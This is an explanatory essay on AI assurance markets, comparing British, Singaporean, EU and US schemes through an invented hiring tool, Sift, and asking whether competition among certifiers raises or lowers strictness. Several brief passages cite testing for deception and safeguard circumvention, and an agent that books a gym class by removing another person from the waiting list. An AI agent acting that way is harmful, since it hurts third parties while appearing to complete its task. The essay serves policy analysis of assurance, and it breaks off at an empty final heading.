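# Competition between jurisdictions and certifiers for AI assurance: a race to the top or to the bottom?

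## What AI assurance is and who supplies it

AI assurance is the work of testing, auditing or certifying an AI system, or the company that develops it, so that other people can rely on the result. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and the hospital's insurer both want to know whether it works, but neither can inspect its inner workings, so somebody else checks it and issues a report or certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies doing this work in Britain at more than 524 and the market's value in 2024 at about £1.01 billion.

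The same government wants Britain to be "a world-leader in AI assurance services", and other governments run schemes of their own. Private certifiers also compete for clients. This competition becomes a race to the top if buyers reward certificates they can trust, because each supplier then gains by being stricter or more accurate than its rivals. If developers can instead choose whichever supplier is easiest to satisfy, suppliers gain by being laxer, and the result is a race to the bottom. The outcome depends partly on whether buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lax one and whether wrong certificates are discovered soon enough to hurt whoever issued them.

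### One product and its paperwork

Most of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from conformity assessment, the older practice of checking kettles, boilers and laboratories against written requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled, and notes that an assessment can also show that they are not. People who work on AI use the same words more loosely. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research for the British government, describes UK organisations that mean different things by the same term. An invented product may help to clarify the meanings.

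Calder, a small software company in Leeds, sells Sift, a tool that reads and ranks job applications. Sift runs on a large language model that Calder rents from a big AI developer. A Dutch supermarket chain is thinking of buying Sift.

Calder begins by *testing*. It feeds Sift ten thousand old applications and counts how often the tool ranks a woman below an equally qualified man. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that a test produces information, and that deciding whether the result is good enough is a separate step.

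*Evaluation* is a wider term, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Calder's bias test is an evaluation, and so is an expert's opinion on whether ten thousand old applications from Leeds resemble the ones a Dutch supermarket will receive. The paper reserves *verification* for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as Calder's claim that it deletes applicants' data after ninety days.

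Next, Calder hires Northgate, an outside firm, to do an *audit*. Northgate's staff follow a documented procedure in which they collect records, interview engineers, perhaps rerun some tests, and compare what they find with a list of requirements. If Northgate then issues a formal statement that Calder or Sift meets a named standard, that is *certification*. Certification has to come from an outsider. If Calder signed the statement itself, it would be a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards.

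The supermarket has never heard of Northgate. *Accreditation*, a formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work, is meant to address that. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) makes these findings. A certifier certifies Calder, and an accreditor accredits the certifier, though people often confuse the two terms. Accreditation covers only the stated kind of work, so a firm accredited to audit food hygiene has not shown that it understands language models.

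The last term is *recognition*, one jurisdiction's acceptance of certificates or test results issued in another. If the Netherlands recognises the British certificate, Calder need not pay for a second assessment. Usage of this term varies too. An older NIST primer uses it for a government agency's approval of an accreditation programme, and the ISO vocabulary distinguishes recognising a result (acknowledging that it is valid) from accepting it (using it). In practice, the supermarket needs to know whether it can use a certificate issued in Leeds.

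### Who pays, and who can be misled

Calder is the developer here, Northgate is the assessor, and UKAS is the accreditor. Two governments back them. The supermarket, which acts on the certificate, is the relying party. Britain, with its rules, assessors and supervisors, is the assurance venue, meaning the jurisdiction where Calder obtains its assurance.

Calder chooses and pays Northgate, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Calder also controls most of what Northgate sees. The UK government says assessors often struggle to get the information they need because clients worry about trade secrets, prioritise delivery dates, or do not realise what risks their systems carry. The assessor is therefore the first party in the chain that can be misled, and it has a commercial reason not to complain too loudly. According to Brundage and colleagues, the firms that test the most advanced models also rely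 on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

ISO counts an assessor that the developer hires and pays as a "third party", provided the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reserves the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. By that definition, Northgate is a second party. A buyer who reads "independent third-party certificate" on Calder's website should ask which definition Calder is using.

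Northgate in turn pays UKAS for its accreditation. UKAS can be misled in much the same way, since a certifier can put forward its best auditors and tidiest files. Accreditors have their own ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17011, but Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors themselves attest that they meet it. Accreditors from different countries also evaluate one another, which adds some outside scrutiny. In the 2004 edition of its vocabulary, ISO said that an accreditor's authority "generally" comes from government. The current edition (2020) adds contracts, market acceptance and the owners of certification schemes as possible sources, so an accreditor need not get its authority from a state.

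Governments, which are funded by taxpayers, can back an accreditor, decide whether the law requires a certificate, and do some of the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, test new models before release. Judging an assurance industry by its size can mislead a government, because the number of certificates and the revenue from them are poor measures of whether the certificates are right. The British government openly hopes its industry will grow, and its roadmap projects a market of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI are reduced.

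The supermarket has no contract with Northgate or UKAS. It pays for the assurance through the price of Sift, and every mistake made earlier in the chain reaches it. The job applicants are outside the chain and will probably never see the certificate, but a wrong one harms them most.

### A company, a product or a frontier model

Suppose Northgate's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work. To meet the standard, Calder must have a way of identifying AI risks, put people in charge of them, and regularly review and correct what it does. Calder could do all of this and Sift could still rank applicants unfairly, because the certificate covers Calder's management system rather than the quality of its product.

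Two more standards govern the certifier. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains that ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds the technical competence needed for AI. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) commits Singapore to the same two standards. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) includes clauses on conflicts of interest and financing, and a binding annex on audit time. The annex matters because auditors' hours are a large part of a certifier's costs, so a firm that wants to undercut its rivals will be tempted to shorten its audits.

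Individual auditors can also hold certificates, under ISO/IEC 17024. In September 2025 the UK government found no certificate of competence in AI assurance from any UKAS-accredited organisation. That changed in August 2026, when PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, obtained UKAS accreditation for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor scheme.

Certifying the product falls under different rules (ISO/IEC 17065). Northgate would examine Sift itself, and would need a standard that specifies what a hiring tool must do. Such standards are scarce. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, from accuracy to human oversight, in which it has asked Europe's standards bodies to write them for the EU's AI Act. A product that complies with a standard the Commission has approved and listed gets a "presumption of conformity", which puts the burden of proof on the authorities if they think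 it breaks the law. ISO/IEC 42001 gives Calder no such benefit. The Commission considers that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and has asked for a new standard instead.

Product certification also developed around products that stay the same. Carnahan and Phelps write that its programmes usually deal with mass-produced goods and aim to ensure that next month's output matches the sample. Sift, by contrast, may run on a different language model next month. They also write that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, gives no confidence that the pot is electrically safe. A certificate for Sift that did not cover the underlying model would have the same gap.

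A different group of assessors tests that model. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The assessors test what such a system can do (could it help somebody carry out a cyberattack?), how it tends to behave (does it deceive its users?) and whether its safeguards hold when a determined person tries to get round them. They report findings, some of which may appear in the document that the developer publishes with the model, but they usually set no pass mark and issue no certificate. In the survey by Brundage and colleagues, which covers practice up to December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and worked under confidential contracts that each developer drew up case by case. Brundage and colleagues want proper audits, graded on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice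 on the lowest level and judge the top two out of reach for now.

An assessor's strictness is the probability that it fails a system that ought to fail. This definition applies directly to product certification. A management-system audit, however, can be strict about the company without assessing the product. Frontier testing has no pass or fail, so the nearest equivalent is the probability that testers find a dangerous ability or weak safeguard when one exists. Comparing the strictness of two venues makes sense only if both do the same type of assessment.

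### Three competitions

Assessors compete for clients. In 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA and Intertek, were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and another twelve were working through their applications. Calder can ask several of them for quotes. It can also ask around to find out which is the most lenient, and choosing a certifier for that reason is venue shopping.

Jurisdictions compete to host the assessors and to have certificates issued on their territory. They offer an accreditor, a set of rules, perhaps some public money, and the hope that other countries will accept the results. Assessors can move between jurisdictions or operate in several at once. BSI (2026), the British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work from the British, Dutch and American accreditors, and was the first to hold all three. Such a firm could in principle steer its business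 towards the least demanding accreditor. BSI's announcement contains no sign that it does so, and a firm may well collect accreditations because customers in each country trust their own accreditor.

The third competition is for AI developers, whom governments try to attract or keep with light regulation. Public debate tends to confuse it with the other two, but it concerns what the law requires of a company, while the others concern who checks the company and how well. A country could have light rules and strict assessors, or heavy rules and assessors who approve everyone.

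Still, light regulation can affect the market for assurance. Software that analyses CVs, such as Sift, counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, and the duties for such systems were to begin in August 2026. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported a proposal to postpone them as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. The postponement is now law, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. If Calder was planning to pay for an assessment in the summer of 2026 because the duties were about to begin, it can now wait sixteen months. Northgate, which may have hired auditors for the rush, has to compete harder for the remaining clients. A country that hoped to host assessments for the European market has fewer to host. Groves and colleagues anticipated this effect in general terms, arguing that regulation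 has been one of the main reasons to buy assurance, so deregulation weakens demand and leaves more to market pressure.

The delay had practical causes as well as competition for developers. These included the late designation of assessment bodies and a lack of standards for them to assess against (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The delay need not make assessors laxer. Certificates issued in August 2026 without agreed standards might have been worth very little, and the extra months give the standards bodies time to finish.

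### Why nobody may notice

Assurance is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge it even after using it. With most purchases, such as a restaurant meal, the buyer sooner or later finds out whether they were good. The usual example of a credence good is a car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Assurance is even harder to judge than a car repair.

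After a year with Sift, the supermarket can observe the people it hired but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If Sift has been turning away good candidates over fifty, the supermarket won't be able to tell from its shops. If a journalist uncovers the bias, Northgate can reply that Calder has updated the software since the audit. The update may even explain the bias since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. If no scandal comes, the supermarket still doesn't know whether Northgate was careful or Sift was fine all along.

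A certifier's standards could slip a long way and hardly any customer could tell from experience. Suppose a hundred hiring tools apply for certificates and ten of them ought to fail. A certifier that catches 90 per cent of bad tools rejects nine and certifies ninety-one, one of them bad. If it catches only 50 per cent, it rejects five and certifies ninety-five, five of them bad. Suppose also that a bad tool has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a failure that somebody notices and traces back to it. The whole market would then average one such failure every ten years under the strict regime and one every two years under the lax one. With five times as many bad tools in use, a single buyer's yearly chance of a visible failure would still be only about 1 in 190, up from about 1 in 900.

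Real figures to replace these do not seem to exist. The UK government says the quality of the assurance sold in its market is "currently unclear". It also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves do harm, though that finding is about the tools and not the firms that use them. An insurer that covered all ninety-odd buyers would be more likely to spot the change than any one of them, if it recorded who had certified what.

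## The governments and certifiers now competing

Calder can now seek assurance in several places, but the schemes serve different purposes. The British government is trying to raise the quality of AI assessors, and Singapore accredits the firms that test AI. European Union product law includes assessment, and some products cannot be sold without a certificate. American states have passed or proposed their own rules, and private companies sell certificates that no law requires.

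### Britain starts with the auditors

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance: certifying or registering individual auditors, accrediting whole firms, or putting a quality mark on particular procedures, such as Northgate's method for auditing bias. It excluded the certification of AI products, so the Dutch supermarket could not use anything in the plan to find out whether Sift is fair. Calder would gain only indirectly, if Northgate's auditors became better at their work or better known for it.

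The government chose to start with individuals rather than procedures or firms, mainly because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Assurance firms combine procedures differently for each client, which makes it hard to certify the procedures one at a time. Best practice is also still changing, and a quality mark could imply that experts agree when they don't. The government also worried about cost, and pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the expense has put many firms off. There were also few standards for accrediting firms.

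Professional certification depends on training that is still patchy, and the government thought it premature to create a regulated profession like law or dentistry. Qualifications also address competence more than independence. A better-trained auditor will miss less, but she still has a reason to play down what she finds if her employer depends on the fee from the company she audits.

In June 2026 ministers gave the work to a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for people in IT. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has a year to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a statement of the information assessors need from clients. It must also recommend how the industry can grow in Britain and abroad. Since the code is voluntary, an auditor who broke it could presumably keep working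 unregistered.

Several of the bodies involved have an interest in the result. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of designing a register. BSI, another member, sells certification. techUK, the trade association for technology companies, leads an advisory group that, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), gives a voice to the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". Accountants have an interest too. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of technology policy, says that ISAE 3000, an existing standard for assurance work, can be applied to AI, though people disagree about whether it is enough. It would be hard to write a useful skills framework without such bodies. The consortium also includes the Ada Lovelace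 Institute, a research body that does not sell certification.

The British market would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year for eleven years to reach the size that the government's roadmap projects for 2035. It already employs an estimated 12,500 people. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of it, so its total value overstates how much independent assessment is for sale. The government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, about 1 per cent of the market's value in 2024. A year later, techUK's *One year on* reported that the National Physical Laboratory was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, has since left office.

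If Calder wants someone to examine Sift itself, it has to buy that service privately. BSI, for example, sells tests of algorithms, models and datasets, and bases its bias measurements on an international technical document. A good report might help Calder win customers, but it brings no legal benefit under the roadmap.

### Singapore's free accreditation

On 14 October 2026 Singapore named the first five companies in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation checks that each applicant can do the kinds of testing it claims to do, and examines its finances and capacity to deliver. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only those kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single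 safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The Singapore Accreditation Council separately accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

Calder could hire one of the five to test Sift. It would receive findings from a tester whose competence had been checked, but no certificate that Sift is safe. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test does not cover later updates to a system or problems that arise when a customer connects it to other software. Whoever commissions the test is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

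In the terms it published before the launch, the foundation charged testing firms nothing to apply for or hold accreditation, and offered to introduce them to possible clients. It also asked the firms for "a commitment of business activity in Singapore".

Free accreditation removes a conflict of interest that exists in Britain, where certifiers pay UKAS to judge them. The foundation loses no fee when it turns a tester away. Annual renewal also helps, because the foundation can drop a weak firm without having to prove misconduct. The requirement to do business in Singapore is harder to explain as a test of competence, since a firm in Leeds could test a chatbot well without meeting it. A local presence might make a tester easier to supervise. It would also bring work to Singapore, which is probably one reason for the requirement.

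Teo (2026), Singapore's minister for digital development, says openly in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that countries compete for AI business, some on market size and others on computing power or capital. Singapore cannot outspend the biggest of them, so it will offer trust, and safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She argues that a trusted place to build AI may eventually attract more business than one that is merely fast. This is the case for a race to the top, and it depends on companies and researchers preferring well-governed places. Teo says they should consider governance when deciding where to go, but she does not show that they do.

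Singapore's government is also trying to influence how AI is tested in other countries. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes the proposal as building on IMDA's testing guides. A common method would help buyers everywhere compare results from different countries. The standard would also give an early advantage to testers who already follow IMDA's guides.

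Some of this material draws on a pilot that began in 2025, in which IMDA and the foundation paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. When IMDA announced the first accredited firms, it also published a guide to testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Under the guide, testers should examine the steps an agent took as well as the result, because an agent can book the right gym class by removing someone else from the waiting list. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the guide, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies know a great deal about agents, but they also sell products that might fail a strict test.

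### What European law requires

European law has more force than the British and Singaporean schemes because it can keep a product off the market. Some developers must use a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has examined and designated for a specified kind of work. The same authority must then monitor the body, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the notified body, as Calder does with Northgate, but here a favourable decision gives the developer access to the whole European market.

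The AI Act does not require a notified body to assess Sift. The Act lists eight areas of use as high-risk, among them hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that notified bodies currently have a role in only one of the eight, biometrics, which includes software that identifies people by their faces. In the other seven, the developer assesses its own product. Even the maker of a biometric system doesn't need a notified body if it fully follows approved standards. The supermarket could therefore buy a version of Sift that met every requirement of the Act without any outsider having examined it, and a certificate from Northgate would be optional.

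AI can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a toy. The law for that product then mainly determines whether an outsider must check the AI. Where toy law lets a manufacturer rely on approved standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer can still do so after adding AI if it also follows approved standards or specifications for the AI. Late standards may therefore bring notified bodies more work, because manufacturers cannot rely on a standard that does not exist yet. The July regulation removed another source of work by taking machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

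The duties for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028, eight months after those for hiring tools and the other listed uses. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without a new certificate, as long as its design does not change significantly. This concession rewards developers for launching early and reduces assessors' business. It may help software companies less than toymakers, because software changes often.

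Late designation of assessors was one reason for the postponement, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not start until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess all medical devices that contain AI. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and differences in how countries apply the rules. Its members have an interest in a simpler procedure because they must go through it, but the European Commission had also acknowledged the delays when it proposed the change.

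As a stopgap, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already designated under certain product laws may also assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. A body that works under several product laws can make one application for all of them. Official codes will then specify the types of AI that each body may assess, much as Singapore limits each accredited tester to the work it has shown it can do.

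Britain and Singapore both describe AI assurance as an industry they want. The European regulation treats it mostly as a cost to manufacturers, and many of its provisions are meant to prevent duplicate checks. The EU wants a single market where people trust AI enough to use it, and any business this creates for assessors is a by-product.

### American states and private standards

In the United States, the states have taken the lead. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of its kind. A compulsory audit guarantees that auditors will have customers, but it does not by itself make them strict, because a developer that has to buy an audit may still look for an easy one.

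Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should assess AI. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This certificate would be much more valuable to Calder than anything on offer in Britain. A wrongly issued one would also be more dangerous, because an injured person might lose the chance of compensation as well as the protection of a proper check. If several organisations could issue certificates, the attorney general would have to be willing to remove the lax ones. AB 1405 was more modest, and proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. A register helps buyers identify an auditor but doesn't tell them how good the auditor is.

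At federal level too, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not define who is qualified to assess AI. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation said it started its programme partly because there was no clear definition, according to the government's Economic Development Board (EDB). Without an agreed definition, any firm can call itself an AI auditor and compete with one that has spent years learning the work.

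Private companies have begun to write definitions of their own. AIUC-1, for instance, is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines certification with insurance. A developer can use the certificate to reassure business customers, and the insurance can pay for some of the damage if the agent fails. This combination could make certification stricter, since an insurer that certifies bad agents has to pay claims on them. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss the company bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

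### When the promoter is also the supervisor

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, argued that the standard for accrediting assessors should be high enough to ensure quality but not so high that it stifles competition, since new firms may bring better methods. That seems right, but it leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever sets the standard, and an agency whose job is to make the industry grow will be tempted to set it low.

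In Singapore, related public bodies handle almost every part of AI assurance. IMDA, which describes its work as fostering growth in technology and media "in concert with progressive regulations", writes testing guides. Its subsidiary uses the guides to accredit testers, then finds clients for them. The Economic Development Board, which exists to attract investment, publicises the programme.

Suppose one of the five accredited firms tests a clinic's chatbot and misses a fault that exposes patients' records. The foundation, which publicised the firm's accreditation and might have introduced the firm to the clinic, would have to decide whether to withdraw that accreditation. It could withdraw it, because Singapore is staking its reputation on trust and a cover-up would damage that reputation more than one bad tester. It could also say nothing and let the accreditation expire. The foundation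 would be under more pressure to act quickly if patients or journalists were likely to learn of the fault anyway.

Britain separates the roles somewhat better. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes the industry, while UKAS, a separate organisation, decides on accreditation. But UKAS sits on the consortium the department convened, which has to both write a code of ethics and plan the industry's growth. A strict code would probably exclude some of the firms the consortium is supposed to help grow.

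The European Commission also has a double role, as both supervisor and assessor of some AI systems. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually has sole power to supervise that system. If the system also needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Commission is responsible for that too. Developers of these systems cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, since there is only one. But if the Commission approves a system it should have rejected, the officials who ought to expose the mistake work for the institution that made it. The AI Office may also run a "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies develop and test new products. The legal purposes of a sandbox include getting products to market faster.

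### How much rivalry there is

Governments want to be known for AI assurance. When the British consortium was announced, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said it could help to turn Britain into "the most trusted place in the world to develop, deploy and assure AI". IMDA (2026) gives Singapore a similar aim, to be "a trusted hub to develop, test and deploy" AI. These slogans don't show that any company has moved from one country to the other, or that anybody has relaxed a test to attract one.

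Singapore's terms are better evidence of rivalry, because the foundation gives up fees and spends effort on finding clients for testers, and it expects local business in return. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, has invited more experienced testing firms to apply. The British government was watching Singapore in 2025, when it mentioned the testing pilot there as an example of other countries paying for research into assurance. This looks like competition to host good testers, and it could make testing better. Free accreditation can also be strict. To judge how strict Singapore's is, one would want to know how many firms applied and failed, as well as the names of the five that passed.

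Venue shopping is a narrower matter because it requires venues that can replace one another, and most of these cannot. Calder could not use a Singaporean test report in place of the assessment that European law requires, and hiring a registered British auditor would not make Sift a certified product. A company might well obtain all three for separate purposes.

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are closer substitutes, because accreditors in different countries hold certifiers to the same international standards. If Calder found one country's certifiers too demanding, it could try another's. The European system also gives developers a choice, because they may use a suitable notified body in any member state and then sell throughout the Union. If one national authority designated bodies after a cursory check, developers from all the other countries could use them. The shortage that Team-NB predicts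 would discourage leniency for a while, because a notified body with a long queue doesn't need to be lenient to win clients. But it would also put pressure on national authorities to designate more bodies quickly, and they may approve weak ones in their hurry.

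## When competition raises standards and when it lowers them

In a *race to the bottom*, jurisdictions or certifiers gain by being laxer than their rivals, and strictness falls across the whole market as a result. In a *race to the top*, they gain by being stricter or more accurate, and strictness rises. A single body can lower its standards without starting a race to the bottom, as when a national authority approves a weak assessor because it is short of time, or when one certifier passes everybody and then loses its clients to more careful firms.

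The words "or more accurate" are there because strictness alone is easy to achieve. A venue that failed every system would catch all the bad ones, but nobody with a good system would use it. In *The Race to the Middle*, an article on competition between American states, Magnuson (2020) notes that scholars disagree about whether "the top" means the best rules or merely stricter ones. For an assessor, the best result is catching bad systems without rejecting many good ones.

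Races to the top or the bottom may be uncommon. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. It argues that a race requires companies that move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments that write their rules to influence those moves. It found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. The equivalent in AI assurance would be developers who choose a jurisdiction or certifier partly for its strictness, and jurisdictions or certifiers that adjust their strictness to attract developers.

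### What can look like a race

Falling prices are poor evidence of a race to the bottom, because a certifier can cut its fee with or without becoming less strict. Suppose Northgate halves the fee it charges Calder. If Northgate has automated the collection of records, it may catch as many bad systems as before, and Calder gets a better deal. If it now sends one auditor for a day instead of three for a week, its strictness has probably fallen.

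Competition can also keep standards from rising. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reviews research on whether global trade weakens regulation. One study it cites found that air quality had improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States, where a race to the bottom should have made it worse. Vogel and Kagan caution that governments may still avoid the even stricter rules their citizens want, for fear of losing business. That would be a harm caused by competition, but not a race to the bottom, because standards would not fall. It would also be hard to detect without knowing how strict the rules would otherwise have been.

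Competition may simply make venues more alike. Magnuson argues that American states often copy one another's laws because a state that adopts a common rule can see how it has worked elsewhere, and companies already understand it. Copying also keeps the state's system compatible with its neighbours' and gives Congress less reason to intervene. Magnuson calls this a "race to the middle", and warns that a mediocre rule can crowd out a better one just because more states use it. Something similar may be happening in AI assurance. Britain and Singapore hold certifiers of AI management systems to the same two international standards, and a certificate based on a familiar standard is probably easier to sell abroad than one based on a slightly better but little-known standard.

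Strict rules can also spread from a large market to smaller ones without venues competing for business. Vogel called this the California effect in an earlier book. A company that wants to sell in a rich, strict market must build its product to that market's standard. Once it has paid to do so, it has reason to want the same standard at home, because making one version is cheaper than making two and its domestic rivals have not yet adapted.

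Vogel and Kagan list four circumstances that make the California effect more likely:

- the rule concerns the product itself rather than how a factory makes it;
- the strict market is large compared with the exporter's own;
- adapting costs little compared with the value of access;
- the exporter's main foreign market is a good deal stricter than its home market.

A large market need not be a strict one, however. In finance or telecommunications, a rich country may prefer lax rules and export those.

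In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) makes a similar argument about the European Union, which she considers the only jurisdiction that can unilaterally influence others' rules in fields as varied as privacy, antitrust and health. According to a Cato Institute review of her later book, multinationals find it hard either to give up the EU's 500 million consumers or to make a different product for each set of rules. The review adds that after American technology firms complied with the EU's data protection law, they lobbied Congress to use it as a template, partly so that competitors selling only in the United States would face the same costs.

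The evidence for these effects is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* reports results consistent with a California effect among developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission standards. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined the costs of reducing pollution in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. The two findings are compatible, because a car has to meet the rules of the place where it is sold, whereas much of the cost of reducing pollution presumably arises in factories, which don't have to meet the pollution rules of the places where their goods are sold.

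A strict market has this influence because it can keep a product out. Competition between venues can likewise raise standards only if someone is able to keep products out and four other conditions are met.

### Five conditions for a race to the top

The case for a race to the top rests on five premises:

1. *Visible quality.* Relying parties can tell strict venues from lax ones.
2. *Harm borne.* Those who decide whether to accept a certificate suffer, or answer for, the harm if it is wrong.
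3. *Power to refuse.* Someone who controls access to a market can reject certificates from weak venues.
4. *Timely exposure.* Wrong certificates come to light soon enough to affect the venue that issued them.
5. *Something to lose.* A venue loses more from a wrong certificate than it gains by issuing it.

If all five premises hold, a careless venue loses customers or access to a market, and that loss is greater than what it earned by being careless. The argument can still hold if some premises are weak. For instance, a regulator that rejects weak certificates can make up for buyers who don't care how strong a certificate is. But there is a serious objection to each premise.

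Buyers can rarely see how strict an assessor was. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, show in a theoretical model that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. *Coarse Grades*, another economic study of certification, observes that certifiers who award pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential. A supermarket comparing two certified hiring tools may therefore see two identical badges. Pass rates would help only a little, because a certifier that passes 95 per cent of its clients may be lax or may attract good ones. However, if a large insurer studied the certifiers and charged less to cover tools approved by the strict ones, smaller buyers could go by its prices instead of judging the certifiers themselves.

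The people harmed often had no say in accepting the certificate. Magnuson describes the same problem in environmental law, where a polluter does not suffer all the damage from its emissions because the damage crosses borders. The applicants whom Sift wrongly rejects are like the polluter's neighbours. The choice may not even reflect the supermarket's own interests, because the manager who picks Sift gets the credit for filling vacancies cheaply and may have changed jobs before anyone sues. The law can make the supermarket liable, but this helps only if applicants find out that Sift treated them unfairly and can prove it.

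A country may be unable to refuse products that fail its standards, because trade rules can forbid it. Refusing them can also fail to change foreign rules. Vogel and Kagan cite research on the European Community's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. Adapting would have been expensive for the United States, so it kept its rules and lost the exports. Countries may do better as a group. In banking, governments agreed on how much capital banks must hold, which reversed a spiral of deregulation and raised standards. The agreement could benefit even a few countries on their own, and it became more attractive as others joined. By contrast, a common tax on interest payments would have made sense only if many countries took part, and European governments failed to agree on one.

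Exposure may come too late to deter a certifier from issuing a false pass. For example, a certifier might have a reputation worth £1 million, which it would lose if a false pass were exposed. If there is a one-in-four chance of exposure ten years after the audit, and the certifier discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the expected loss is about £96,000 in today's money. The certifier would then profit from giving a false pass to a client worth £100,000. If exposure took one year instead of ten, the expected loss would be about £227,000 and the false pass would no longer be profitable.

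The last premise is the hardest to defend, because competition itself can reduce what a venue has to lose. A certifier that makes a good profit on each client has a future worth protecting. If rivals force its fees down to cost, it makes no profit by staying honest and loses very little if a scandal closes it. So the argument depends on competition to reward strict venues, but also on profits that competition tends to remove. Governments, unlike certifiers, don't go out of business when their assessors fail, and the officials responsible may lose nothing.

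### A worked example

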